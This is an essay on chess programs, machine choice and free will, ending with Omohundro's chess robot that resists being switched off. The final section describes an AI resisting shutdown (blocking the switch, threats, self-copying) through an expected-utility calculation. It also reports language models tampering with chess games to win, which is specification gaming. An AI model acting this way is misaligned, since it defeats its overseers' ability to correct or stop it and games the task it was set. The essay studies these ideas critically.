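If the program looks only one half-move ahead, it calculates that the capture wins a knight (+3) and the pawn move wins nothing (0), so it captures. With two half-moves, it finds that Black can answer the capture by taking the queen. The capture is now worth −6, because Black would choose the lower of −6 and +3, and the pawn move is worth −1, so the program advances the pawn. With three half-moves, it finds that taking the queen would let White give checkmate. Black would therefore save the king, which makes the capture worth +3 and the pawn move worth 0, so the program again chooses the capture.

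Changing only the search depth reverses the program's preference twice. A programmer who checked two half-moves by hand would have wrongly predicted the pawn move.

A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead, three by each player, produces 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine 200 million positions a second, according to The Ringer's *Deep You*, so it would need about nine seconds. A person who checked one line a second without sleeping would need 58 years. The Ringer cites an estimate that Kasparov could look at two positions a second, so he would need 29 years. Looking two half-moves further multiplies the number of lines by 1,225, so Deep Blue would take about three hours and a person checking one line a second would take about 71,000 years.

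Programs save time by pruning the tree. In the example, suppose the program is searching two half-moves ahead and has already calculated that the pawn move loses one point at worst. Once it finds that Black can answer the capture by taking the queen, it can drop the capture without examining Black's other reply, since that reply can't make the capture better than −6. Ensmenger gives 17 to 18 half-moves as the average depth of Deep Blue's tree. Without pruning, searching 17 half-moves deep at 200 million positions a second would take longer than the universe has existed. Even with pruning, a programmer who wanted to predict the move by hand would have millions of lines to follow.

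A program's maker can know the code and the position completely and still have to run the program to learn its move. She already has all the facts that determine the move, unlike someone who doesn't know a starting value or the state of the market. A friend with an identical program and a faster computer could announce the move in advance, because it is already determined. It is like a distant digit of pi, which has a definite value even before anyone has calculated it.

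No computer can search a whole chess game to its end. Ensmenger calculates that the full tree for a typical master's game would contain so many positions that the number has more than 130 digits. Even if every atom in the universe had been a chess computer since the Big Bang, they would not have finished the search. (He credits Deep Blue with only a million moves a second, but The Ringer's figure makes no practical difference.) So the program always stops early and relies on its scoring rule, and it may miss something important just beyond the point where it stops, which chess programmers call the horizon effect. In one of Ensmenger's positions, White can force a win in ten moves, but a program searching fewer than 20 half-moves ahead won't find it. A surprising move may therefore be brilliant or a blunder, and someone watching can't always tell which.

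### The bug in Deep Blue

Kasparov lost a six-game match to Deep Blue in May 1997. Afterwards he wrote that the machine had declined a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes this and points out that nothing in Deep Blue's code resembled a human thought process.

Nautilus also recounts a story from a book by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's programmers. During the match, Deep Blue made a move that some outside analysts thought was weak and others suspected was part of an indirect strategy. The programmers eventually found that a bug had made the machine play a move other than the one it had calculated to be best. They did not fix the bug until after the fourth game.

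The story has grown as people have retold it. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the American forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Kasparov's side took the odd move as a sign that Deep Blue had seen 20 or more moves ahead. Nautilus suggests that Kasparov may have mistaken something that looked like creative randomness for a human sense of danger. But the move Kasparov praised, in which Deep Blue declined to take an advantage, came in the second game, and Silver places the bug in the first. Even Hsu's more modest version shows that expert observers could not tell a programming error from deep strategy by looking at the board.

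The bug also complicates Samuel's slogan. His reply to Wiener allowed for the occasional malfunction, but Deep Blue, unlike a machine with a burnt-out part, was carrying out its code as written. That code included an error the programmers had put in without knowing it.

"When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid," Kasparov said, in a remark that The Ringer quotes from the *New York Times*. Nobody in the hall was in danger, but his fear of the machine was real. He was a player afraid of losing to an opponent he couldn't read. The fear seems to have come partly from not understanding the machine's play and partly from mistakenly crediting it with something like human intuition. Even without that mistake, he still wouldn't have understood its play. Some grandmasters blamed the result partly on shady tactics by IBM.

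### Move 37

Go is harder for a search program than chess because a player has hundreds of moves to consider instead of a few dozen, and because experts don't agree on how to evaluate a position. According to Nautilus, the approach that worked best before 2016 was to play out many partly random games from each candidate move and prefer the moves that led to more wins. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. DeepMind trained the networks first on records of human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

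In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where a professional would hardly ever play so early. David Silver, who led the project, said that AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought at first that it was a mistake. The Ringer reports that observers called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and the match four games to one.

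That figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move. It came from the part of AlphaGo trained to imitate human players, and the rest of the program selected the move anyway because it calculated that the move would help it win. Move 37 showed that AlphaGo could benefit from departing from the human games it had started from. AlphaGo's makers couldn't foresee the move, which is why Johnson and Verdicchio use the program's surprises as an example of autonomy in the engineers' sense.

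The move did not show that AlphaGo had departed from its instructions, which were to find moves likely to win. It also did not show that AlphaGo meant to astonish anyone or saw the beauty that spectators saw. A single move is also weaker evidence of genius than it seems. People remember this one because AlphaGo went on to win, and if it had lost, the commentators' first verdict might have stood. AlphaGo's record over many games, including its earlier 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui, is better evidence of its strength.

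### Learning without human examples

Samuel's program relied on human judgement. He chose the factors, and according to *Arthur Samuel*, a tribute to his work, he also used books of annotated games in which experts had marked good and bad moves. Wiener conceded that the list of factors was rigid and that the program's originality lay in how it weighted them.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, had no such list. Its makers gave it the rules of chess and a procedure for learning from its own games:

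1. A neural network takes in a position and puts out two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before training, both are worthless.
2. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. At each turn it looks ahead, mostly along lines that the network rates as promising.
3. When the game ends, the procedure adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual result, and its probabilities move closer to the moves that the search preferred.
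4. AlphaZero plays again with the adjusted network, and repeats this through millions of games.

If the network rated a position at +0.2 for White and White went on to lose, the adjustment lowers the rating of that position and of others that the network treats as similar. Nobody tells the program that a queen is worth nine pawns. If its play reflects something like that value, it is because playing without a queen tended to end in defeat. The makers decided how large the network would be, how it would learn and what counted as winning, but not whether a particular position was good. They could read the scoring rule in older programs, but AlphaZero's equivalent is an enormous set of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about chess by reading them.

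AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind's paper reported that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero needed to search less because its method of evaluating positions, which no person wrote, was better. The Ringer quotes Sam Ginn, a researcher at Stanford, who said that AlphaZero was "not searching" and was learning exactly as a human would. He was wrong about the searching, and the comparison with human learning is doubtful because no human learns chess by playing millions of games.

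Samuel's slogan still holds in its first sense, because the rules, the learning procedure and the random numbers used in training fully determined what AlphaZero became. The slogan fails in its second sense, more completely than it did in 1960, because nobody gave AlphaZero even the factors.

Researchers have since tried to extract some of this knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that accompanied its preference for one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles built on these patterns and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles of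 the same kind than they had on the first ones.

Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles. Agreeing with AlphaZero's choices is also not quite the same as understanding the reasons for them. But the result fits well with Wiener's prediction that people would eventually be able to understand their machines, but too late to affect what the machines had already done. Here the understanding was partial and came years after the games against Stockfish, though the delay doesn't matter in chess.

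### Predicting the result without the move

DeepMind's engineers could not have predicted AlphaZero's twentieth move, but they could be fairly confident that it would win or draw. The same is true of strong human players. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2008 that a weak player facing Kasparov can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. If she could predict every move, she could play as well as he does.

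AlphaZero's makers could be certain that it would keep to the rules, because the program considers only legal moves. The Ringer describes it as incapable of making an illegal one. Training could not change this, since it affects only which legal moves the program chooses.

AlphaGo's makers expected it to play well because it had done so in earlier games, but generalisations of this kind can fail. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol found a move that AlphaGo had rated as very unlikely, and AlphaGo played badly afterwards and lost. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a more troubling failure in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned by self-play, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. The program was not good at Go, but it steered KataGo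 into unusual positions in which KataGo blundered, a weakness that KataGo's excellent record against normal opponents had not revealed. Human players could learn to use the same method.

The makers of a game-playing program didn't know which move it would choose, but they knew exactly which moves were possible, and they knew the likely result well enough for most purposes. Saying that "nobody can predict what it will do" is therefore incomplete, and it is misleading if it suggests that anything might happen. Someone who imagines that AlphaGo surprised its creators by doing something other than playing Go has misunderstood what they couldn't predict.

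A predictable result is reassuring, however, only if people want that result. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to train on war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while the country perished. Its makers could have predicted correctly that it would follow the rules and get a high score. Samuel's reply that a machine has no will doesn't address this danger, because a machine without a will could still play well under badly written scoring rules.

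## Whether a chess program chooses its moves

People say that AlphaGo "chose" its 37th move, and the word seems natural. Johnson and Verdicchio would call it shorthand, because they hold that autonomy in a person differs from autonomy in a computer. A chess program is a good test of that claim because it has several possible moves, calculates what each would lead to and selects one, which is much of what people do when they choose.

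### Having options

The AI researcher David McAllester (2005) defended the comparison in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, a short reply to a question about free will. He began with the common feeling that a person's future is open while she is undecided between two options, which makes it hard to believe that a computer could simulate her. He answered that a chess program partway through its calculation is in the same situation. It is fair to say that the program considers moves and evaluates their consequences. The code and the position already determine its move, but it could still advance its king's pawn, if "could" means that the rules allow it.

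According to McAllester, a person is free if she has options, and she should consider them before she acts. A system can have options and still select one by a deterministic calculation. So free will in this sense is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later.

A reader who signed as Homin objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going one way or another and its speed and angle "choose" the path. The best reply is that nothing in the rock represents the path it doesn't take or compares that path with the one it does. A chess program's memory holds the positions that its moves would lead to, each with a score, and changing one score can change the move. For example, a program that rates a capture at +3 and a pawn move at 0 will capture, but if someone lowers the capture's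 score to −1, it will move the pawn instead.

This reply adds comparison to McAllester's definition, since a move can be legal whether or not anything compares it with others. The blog essay *Reflections in a Chessboard* shows why this matters by describing an imaginary deck of cards, each with a chess position on the front and a master's recommended move on the back. Anyone could play good chess by looking up the cards, but the deck wouldn't be playing chess. The deck is a paper version of Russell and Norvig's program with a complete table of moves, and the master did all the comparing when he wrote the cards. Deep Blue, which the essay treats as no different, compares its moves during the game. Whether something chooses therefore depends on how it arrives at a move, which the moves alone may not reveal.

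Homin also wanted a definition of free will that excludes determined behaviour, because that is how people use the term. McAllester's argument can't settle this, because someone who worries about determinism wants to know whether the other move could have happened with everything else exactly the same, not whether the rules allowed it. The argument does show that a system can be undecided while its decision is already fixed.

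### A thousand games, played twice

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess programs to work out what "could have" means, first in a paper with Christopher Taylor and again in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003). The Information Philosopher's web page *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes part of the example and disputes Dennett and Taylor's conclusion.

Two programs, A and B, play a series of games against each other on one computer. They sometimes use a pseudo-random number generator, so no two games are alike. But if someone restarts the computer, the generator produces the same digits and the series repeats move for move.

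Suppose program A wins all of its first thousand games against program B. A wins because of how it searches and scores positions. The fact that the computer is deterministic doesn't explain the wins, because B's moves are just as determined. A has an ability that B lacks, and people can discover it by watching both programs play many slightly different games.

The same method gives a meaning to "could have done otherwise". The program in the earlier chess example took a knight after looking three half-moves ahead. It would do so every time with the same code, position and depth, but would advance a pawn instead if it looked only two half-moves ahead. It would not move a rook diagonally at any depth. In this sense, it could have advanced the pawn but could not have moved the rook diagonally, even though the computer is deterministic. Taylor and Dennett think people need nothing more than this,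 and that indeterminism "adds nothing in the way of worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences".

Dennett also argued that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable, an argument that *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) examines in detail. If "inevitable" means "unavoidable", a program that detects a threatened checkmate and moves its king has avoided something. One objection is that the checkmate was never going to happen, because the code and the position had already determined that the king would escape. Dennett's sense of avoiding is still useful, because some programs are better at it than others, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants the future to be open.

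In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett called Deep Blue an intentional system, meaning that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. But he thought these beliefs and desires were "skeletal" and not quite enough for the guilty mind that criminal law requires. He did not conclude that chess programs are as free as people, and according to Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, he wrote in *Freedom Evolves* that human freedom is real and "found in only one species, us".

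### Dice and people of principle

One of McAllester's readers asked whether a chess program would have free will if it picked at random among equally good moves. Its opponents would find it harder to predict, but dice are unpredictable too, and they don't choose anything. The program would still weigh its moves exactly as before, and the random number would only decide between moves it rated equally.

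But an autonomous person can be easy to predict. The philosopher Christian List dislikes alcohol, so his friends know what he will order in a restaurant. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) insists that the choice is still his. He also discusses Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett considered the refusal free even though Luther had no alternative, because Luther took responsibility for it. List thinks Luther had an alternative but could take it only by abandoning his values. On either reading, deciding by coin toss would not have made Luther more autonomous.

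Autonomous people sometimes use chance. Michael Wheeler (2020), in *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, mentions tennis players who spin a racket to settle who serves first. The players themselves choose to use chance, whereas a trading agent that breaks ties at random does so because its designers chose that method.

### Four measures of autonomy

If unpredictability doesn't distinguish a person from a thermostat, something else must. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who worked on AI and psychology, looked for the difference in how their behaviour is controlled.

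Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, started from two intuitions that conflict. An ant's winding path may be only a series of reactions to pebbles and twigs, in which case the ground seems to steer the ant. This suggests that a creature with an internal plan is more autonomous. But researchers who were then building insect-like robots thought that a robot carrying out somebody else's plan was a mere puppet. Boden's solution was to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with three measures:

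- **Shaped by experience.** How far does a thing's response depend on its own past, and not only on its present surroundings?
- **Self-generated.** How far did the mechanisms behind its behaviour arise within it, without a designer imposing them?
- **Open to its own revision.** How far can it reflect on those mechanisms and change them to suit its wider concerns?

Learning differs from self-generation, because a designer can deliberately build in how a creature will respond to its experience. Boden calls behaviour self-generated when it emerges from processes that organise themselves, and gives the example of Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds. Each bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the speed and direction of its neighbours, and move towards the middle of the group. The flock divides around an obstacle and re-forms on the other side, although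 there is no rule about flocks. Wheeler points out that some chemical reactions and slime moulds also organise themselves, so self-organisation alone can't be enough for autonomy.

Wheeler thinks that even all three measures together leave something out. He argues that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own life-plan and change it in the light of experience and evidence. This raises the question of what makes a plan the agent's own, and perhaps whether an agent needs consciousness to have one. Wheeler suggests first asking an easier question, whether a machine could revise the beliefs, desires and values that govern its behaviour. He cites work on the brain by Niker, Reiner and Felsen, who argue that people may do this by Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives.

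Suppose a law student thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would be happier as a teacher. She tries teaching for a term and enjoys it. She thinks this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if teaching suits her better, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her new estimate is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67 per cent

and so she may change her plans. A simple program could do this calculation. But it only revises her belief about what would make her happy. It takes for granted that happiness should decide her career, and no term of teaching could show that by itself. Bayesian inference therefore explains how an agent might revise a plan better than it explains how an agent might come to have values in the first place.

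### Scoring five cases

Neither Boden nor Wheeler scored the cases below, and several of the scores are open to dispute. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools.

| | Shaped by experience | Self-generated | Open to its own revision | Own life-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None | None |
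| Deep Blue | Low | Low (disputed) | None | None |
| AlphaZero | High | High (disputed) | None (disputed) | None |
| Current language-model agent | High (disputed) | Medium (disputed) | Medium (disputed) | Low (disputed) |
| Adult human | High | High (disputed) | High (disputed) | High |

Deep Blue scores low on self-generation because its designers did much of the analysis for it. But Dennett argued in *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, that Kasparov also benefited from a vast amount of earlier chess exploration, through players, coaches and books. If inherited work counts against Deep Blue, it should also count against Kasparov. The important difference may be in revision, since Kasparov could examine a teacher's advice and reject it.

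AlphaZero learned how to evaluate a position without being taught, but people gave it its learning procedure and the goal of winning. It therefore scores high on self-generation for its play and zero for its goal. Training also changed the mechanisms behind its play, but Boden would probably not count this as revision, because when she discusses programs that improve by mutation and selection, she distinguishes that process from conscious reflection.

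The language-model agent is the hardest to score. Training shapes it heavily, but mostly through text other people wrote, and whether this counts as its own experience is debatable. Nobody writes its particular strategies, though its developers train it towards some kinds of conduct and away from others. It can criticise a plan and write a better one, but it usually can't alter the numbers inside the model, and its written criticism may not describe the process that produced the plan. Boden thought conscious deliberation needs a step-by-step process, which she did not find in the neural networks of 1993. An agent that writes out its steps and reads them back has something like this, whether or not it is conscious. The agent's plans usually serve a task somebody else set, and end when the task does.

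People don't score perfectly either, since nobody generates her own genes or upbringing. Boden mentions evidence from psychology that conscious thought matters less to behaviour than people believe, and notes that people often take unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. For example, an International Master who commented on McAllester's post recalled telling McAllester in the 1980s that he usually considered two or three moves in a position, which McAllester found hard to believe. The player later wondered whether his brain briefly took in every legal move without his noticing. If so, much of the choosing happened before he was aware of any options.

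### A difference in kind

Placing machines and people on Boden's scale doesn't quite show that they differ only in degree, because a score of zero means an ability is absent. If a chess program cannot reflect on its own aims at all, a stronger chess program may be no closer to doing so.

A follower of Kant would say that the program differs from a human player in how it relates to rules. Deep Blue never makes an illegal move, but Dennett observes that cheating is "literally unthinkable" to it. A human player could move a rook diagonally while her opponent is out of the room, but she doesn't because she knows the rule and accepts it. Deep Blue conforms to the rules roughly as a leaf conforms to the laws of nature.

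This argument works well against Deep Blue but less well against a language-model agent, which can receive a rule in words, mention it in a plan and then break it. Such an agent has something like a representation of the rule. A Kantian can reply that the agent must also recognise the rule's authority over it. That is a reasonable requirement, but it is much harder to test than whether a program can cheat.

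Other people think that choosing requires consciousness. The essay about the deck of cards objects that the deck has no awareness of the chessmen, and the same objection would apply to a program that searches. List disagrees that free will requires consciousness. He thinks something could in principle act on goals, have alternatives and control its actions without experiencing anything, but he acknowledges that some philosophers think even having goals requires consciousness. If they are right, nobody can settle whether a machine chooses without first settling whether it is conscious. They would also have to explain the chess master's unconscious selection of moves, perhaps by saying that it belongs to a person who is conscious in other ways.

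A related view is that human intelligence depends on a living body. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* argues that perception and thought are bodily processes, which a disembodied program can at best mimic. This may be true of human thought, but it doesn't follow that only things with living bodies can choose.

### Human choice as computation

Computationalists hold that human mental processes are computations. If they are right, a person weighing two jobs and a program weighing two moves differ in what they compute and how, and a sufficiently different program could do what the person does. Dennett encouraged this line of thought by describing each human cell as a mindless micro-robot. If people are made entirely of such cells and still have free will, having mechanical parts can't rule out free will in a machine.

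That argument removes an objection to free will in machines, but it doesn't show that any machine has free will or that the brain computes. The New Atlantis criticizes defenders of AI for casually describing the mind as software and the brain as hardware, and for rarely justifying this by reference to how computers work.

List tries to avoid the question of what minds are made of. He sets three conditions for free will: the system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must sometimes have alternatives, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. Someone who plans a crime meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker who breaks a vase does not. To find out whether a machine meets them, List would ask whether treating it as an agent that makes choices best explains its behaviour.

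List agrees that a computer may be deterministic in its circuits, but argues that alternatives belong to a higher level of description. The trading agent that broke ties with a seed from 0 to 15 can illustrate this. If someone describes it only as facing a tie, both purchases are possible, because eight seeds lead to each, but only one is possible if the description includes the seed. A critic will say that the other purchase seemed possible only because the first description left something out. List replies that more detail doesn't always make an explanation better. For example, his intention explains why he raises his arm to vote, and an exact description of his neurons would not help. Almost 60 per cent of the philosophers in a survey he cites think that free will is compatible with determinism, although they don't all reconcile the two in the way he does.

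Unlike McAllester, List denies that a chess computer has free will. He says people can explain it just as well, and more simply, as a device that maps each position to the next. This is the weakest part of his argument, because nobody could write out that mapping for a program like Deep Blue. The practical way to specify it is to describe how the program scores and compares moves. List partly admits this in a footnote. He also says an AI system may have free will if it is too complex for people to explain in any other way. Deep Blue has a fairly good claim by that standard, so the test seems to measure the limits of human explanation as well as the nature of the machine.

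Language models raise different problems. They can give inconsistent answers to different users, which is a reason to doubt they have stable beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that such machines don't act on their own, because people start and supervise what the machines do. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. But a prompt usually gives the system its task as well as starting it, whereas the animal wakes to pursue its own needs.

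The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further than List in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), arguing that agents combining a language model with units for memory, planning and execution already have "functional free will". The Debrief's *Does 'Minecraft' Have Free Will?* reports that one of his examples was Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, setting itself tasks and refining its tactics according to what happens. The other was Spitenik, a fictional drone, so he offers only one real case. Voyager also chooses its tasks to serve a general goal of exploration that its makers wrote into its instructions, so it would score low on Wheeler's life-plan.

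Martela's claim is more modest than it sounds, because functional free will sets aside whether anyone is "truly free", as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains. His remark in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that AI is "getting closer and closer to being an adult" goes well beyond that claim. List thinks that animals may have free will in his sense without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. A machine could likewise have free will in List's sense but lack an adult's capacity for moral thought.

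### What Johnson and Verdicchio concede

In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio write that human autonomy is clearly not the same as computational autonomy. They weaken the word "clearly" by conceding that nobody has entirely refuted computationalism. If human choice may turn out to be a kind of computation, it can't be clear that no computer could ever choose as people do, though it can still be clear that a vacuum cleaner doesn't.

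Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that people must decide whether to treat a computational process as human autonomy. If they are right, List's approach gives people a basis for deciding, because one explanation of a machine's behaviour can be better than another. He applies the same test to companies, which he thinks can be agents with free will, although nobody mistakes a company for a human being.

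"Machine Autonomy, Human Autonomy and the Fear of Autonomous AI" later supposes, for the sake of argument, that computationalism is correct and that a superintelligent machine "with real intentions" is possible. Even then, it argues, people would have to make the decisions that led to such a machine, so its advice to watch those people doesn't depend on human and machine autonomy differing in kind.

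Computationalism can also cause a fear of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio note that the first modern computers made many people fear for the idea of what it means to be human. Boden saw the same fear in the way people talk about work. Workers in many trades had complained "I'm a machine" or "I'm a robot" in interviews with the American writer Studs Terkel. Boden thought people found AI threatening because it seemed to show that everyone is literally a machine and that nobody deserves credit for anything. Someone with this fear worries that she has no free will herself, not that machines have it, so learning that a chess program only follows its code would not reassure her. Boden answered that AI helps to explain how a mechanism can be autonomous. She wrote that Terkel's workers really had lost some of their autonomy, but that their working conditions were the cause.

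## The chess robot that resists being switched off

Steve Omohundro built his best-known thought experiment around a chess program. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that he chose the goal of playing good chess because it is simple to understand and "seems harmless".

Omohundro had set out the argument eight years earlier, in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis. In the talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Johnson and Verdicchio treat a later version of this robot as a prime example of confusion about autonomy. They are right if the argument depends on the machine having a will of its own. Otherwise, their diagnosis misses one source of the fear of AI.

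### The calculation

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. This one counts games won against good players. The expected utility of an action is the average of the numbers it might lead to, weighted by how probable each one is. The argument then needs five premises:

1. The robot's utility function counts the games it will win in the future.
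2. The robot takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility.
3. Its model of the world includes the off-switch, so it can predict that it will win nothing more once someone presses it.
4. It has some way of stopping that person.
5. Nothing in the utility function counts against the harm this would do.

Omohundro states the first, second and fifth premises and more or less takes the other two for granted.

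Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Blocking the switch would forfeit five games it has already won and would succeed only nine times in ten. Letting the person press the switch scores 0 and blocking it scores 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, so the robot blocks it.

The robot tries to stay on because that helps it win at chess, not because anyone gave it that goal. A goal pursued because it helps with another goal is called an instrumental goal. Omohundro derives several more in the same way. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power and money, which would help it win, and to copy itself, since the copies could play more games. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

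Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Version of the robot | Score for letting someone switch it off | Score for blocking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 85 | Blocks |
| Blocking succeeds 4 times in 100 | 0 | −1 | Complies |
| Designers subtract 90 wins for blocking | 0 | −5 | Complies |
| Same penalty, but the robot expects 1,000 wins | 0 | 805 | Blocks |
| Designers credit it with 100 wins if someone switches it off | 100 | 95 | Complies |

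Worryingly, the robot resists whenever its chance of success is better than one in twenty. A penalty for blocking works only if it is large enough compared with what the robot stands to lose. The credit in the last row works better, but it has to be set carefully. If it were 120 wins, the robot would do better switched off than playing undisturbed, and would have a reason to provoke someone into pressing the switch. Omohundro knows that a few goals, such as turning oneself off, don't produce self-protection. He calls them "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems, but judging by the table, a designer might want something a little like them.

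### "Drive" and "self-protection" as metaphors

Johnson and Verdicchio object that these words are only metaphors when applied to a robot. They argue that what Omohundro calls the robot's self-protection would be computation that people had produced by giving the machine instructions.

Omohundro's prose gives grounds for the complaint. He asks his readers to imagine the outcome from "the chess robot's point of view". He compares the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", then gives an estimate of the proportion of prisoners who are sociopaths. His argument doesn't depend on these passages, and they could easily lead a reader to picture a malicious creature.

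But the calculation is the same without those words, because 85 is still more than 0. A person who is afraid of dying usually minds death itself, not just the projects it would interrupt. The robot's score for being off is low only because of the games it would miss, and giving it the right credit removes its resistance entirely. So Johnson and Verdicchio are correct that its self-protection isn't like a person's, but without the credit the robot still resists being switched off.

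Their suggestion that people would have to instruct the robot to protect itself is less convincing. Nobody instructed the chess program in the earlier example to advance its pawn. It chose the move by looking ahead and applying a scoring rule, and the same kind of procedure would lead Omohundro's robot, which counts wins, to guard its switch.

The robot needs no free will for any of this. It has to be goal-directed, meaning that it predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses among them by a score. Omohundro says that the drives apply to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. These examples help answer the charge that he treats machines as people, but they also show how little follows from having a drive. Something with a reason to continue may lack the means to do so or have competing reasons to stop. Many committees,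 for example, could do more of their work if they carried on, but they still dissolve on schedule.

Someone who fears the robot because they have followed the calculation is not confusing computational autonomy with human autonomy. Their fear may still be mistaken if no such robot can exist.

### Who put the knife in its hand?

Johnson and Verdicchio point out that a robot would need several things to stab someone: an arm that can grab and steer a knife, sensors to locate the victim, her vital organs and its own moving parts, and software to connect all of these. A chess robot needs nothing of the kind. They add that a robot can't pull a trigger unless the instruction to do so is in its memory, because a programmer wrote it or because the machine learned it, and that anyone who thinks otherwise believes in magic.

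This is a good objection to the murder, but a weaker one to the resistance, which takes much less equipment. An arm that can move chess pieces can probably also block a person's hand, and a program with a network connection may not need an arm at all. *The shutdown problem*, a paper that treats the off-switch as an engineering puzzle, mentions that a future digital agent might try to stay on by disabling the switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to other servers, or blocking people's access to its power source. As with Tay, the machine's parts would rule out very little of this, because most of these actions require only the ability to send messages and commands, which people have ordinary commercial reasons to provide.

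Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a European-funded research project, makes a more interesting version of the objection, based on the robot's options instead of its limbs. The makers of a chess program define its search space, the set of possibilities it examines, as the game of chess. The post argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let the program search the space better, but the post calls a step from there to robbing a bank "impossible by definition", because robbing a bank isn't a position on a chessboard.

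That is correct about Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which compare only legal moves and don't represent their own off-switches. The third premise is therefore false of them, however well they play. Omohundro claimed in his talk that the argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference. That claim depends heavily on what "sufficiently powerful" means, because a chess program can become far stronger at chess without ever satisfying the third premise.

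The post then concedes that if people taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. Responsible Intelligent Systems treats this as a trivial case, since the designers have put the dangerous actions into the search space. But the concession means that the danger is possible and depends on what people build, and since 2018 they have built systems with very wide ranges of action. A language-model agent can receive its goal in ordinary words, and nobody lists its possible actions in advance.

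*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, a 2025 Palisade Research study by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, reported that some language models told to beat a strong chess engine "often" tampered with the game. Telling a system to win at chess therefore doesn't necessarily limit it to moves on the board. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 strayed much further. The chess finding is not evidence of self-protection, however, because the models tampered with the game to complete their task, not to avoid being switched off.

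*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), a report on the study for *Fortune*, ran under a picture whose caption said that AI "apparently doesn't like to lose at chess". This is the slip from metaphor that Johnson and Verdicchio complain about. A model can tamper with a game without minding defeat, though the tampering is still a reason to worry.

### Tracing the goal to a person

Johnson and Verdicchio trace the chess robot's goal to a human choice, however long the chain of machines in between. A programmer supplied the goal, or another machine did, and somebody designed that machine or the machine that designed it. If the designer knew that the robot would go on playing chess even when this would kill someone, she was irresponsible to build and release it.

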